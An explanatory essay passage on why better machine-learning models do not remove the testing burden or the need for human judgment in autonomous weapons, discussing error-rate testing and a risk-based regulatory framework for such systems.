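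Even a more intelligent model cannot tell military targets from civilian ones if its inputs lack the information needed to distinguish them. If one white van in ten carries shells and nothing in the camera image distinguishes it, a model using only the image can do no better than give every white van a 10% chance of being military. A model that also read intercepted messages might do better, but its tests would have to cover false and outdated messages as well as unusual vans.

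Proving a low error rate takes as much testing for a better model as for a worse one. An excellent classifier is more likely than a mediocre one to pass a test of 3,000 civilian vehicles, but testers still need all 3,000. If an army also lets the model interpret orders or weigh civilian harm, testers must examine many more kinds of decisions.

Someone also has to choose how much risk to accept. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, adapts a framework from climate policy that separates the hazard (here, the weapon's possible faults) from the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the measures available in response. A better model mainly reduces the hazard and does not change how many people are exposed. The paper treats predictability as a matter of degree and suggests that even a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable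 if it could do only negligible harm. It proposes that a forum of many interested groups decide how much risk is tolerable, but acknowledges that it is hard to say who should belong to the forum when any country might use the weapon.

Under current law, no technical result could make a learned weapon lawful without human judgment, because someone must still decide whether the result applies to a particular attack. An army could build a second system to check this, but then someone would have to decide whether to rely on that system. Research can make the decision much easier. A captain with good test results for a gun that shoots down missiles may only need to confirm that no civilian aircraft are in range before switching it on. An officer who wants to send munitions over a road that farm workers may be using at harvest time has far more to decide, even with equally good evidence about the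 weapon.
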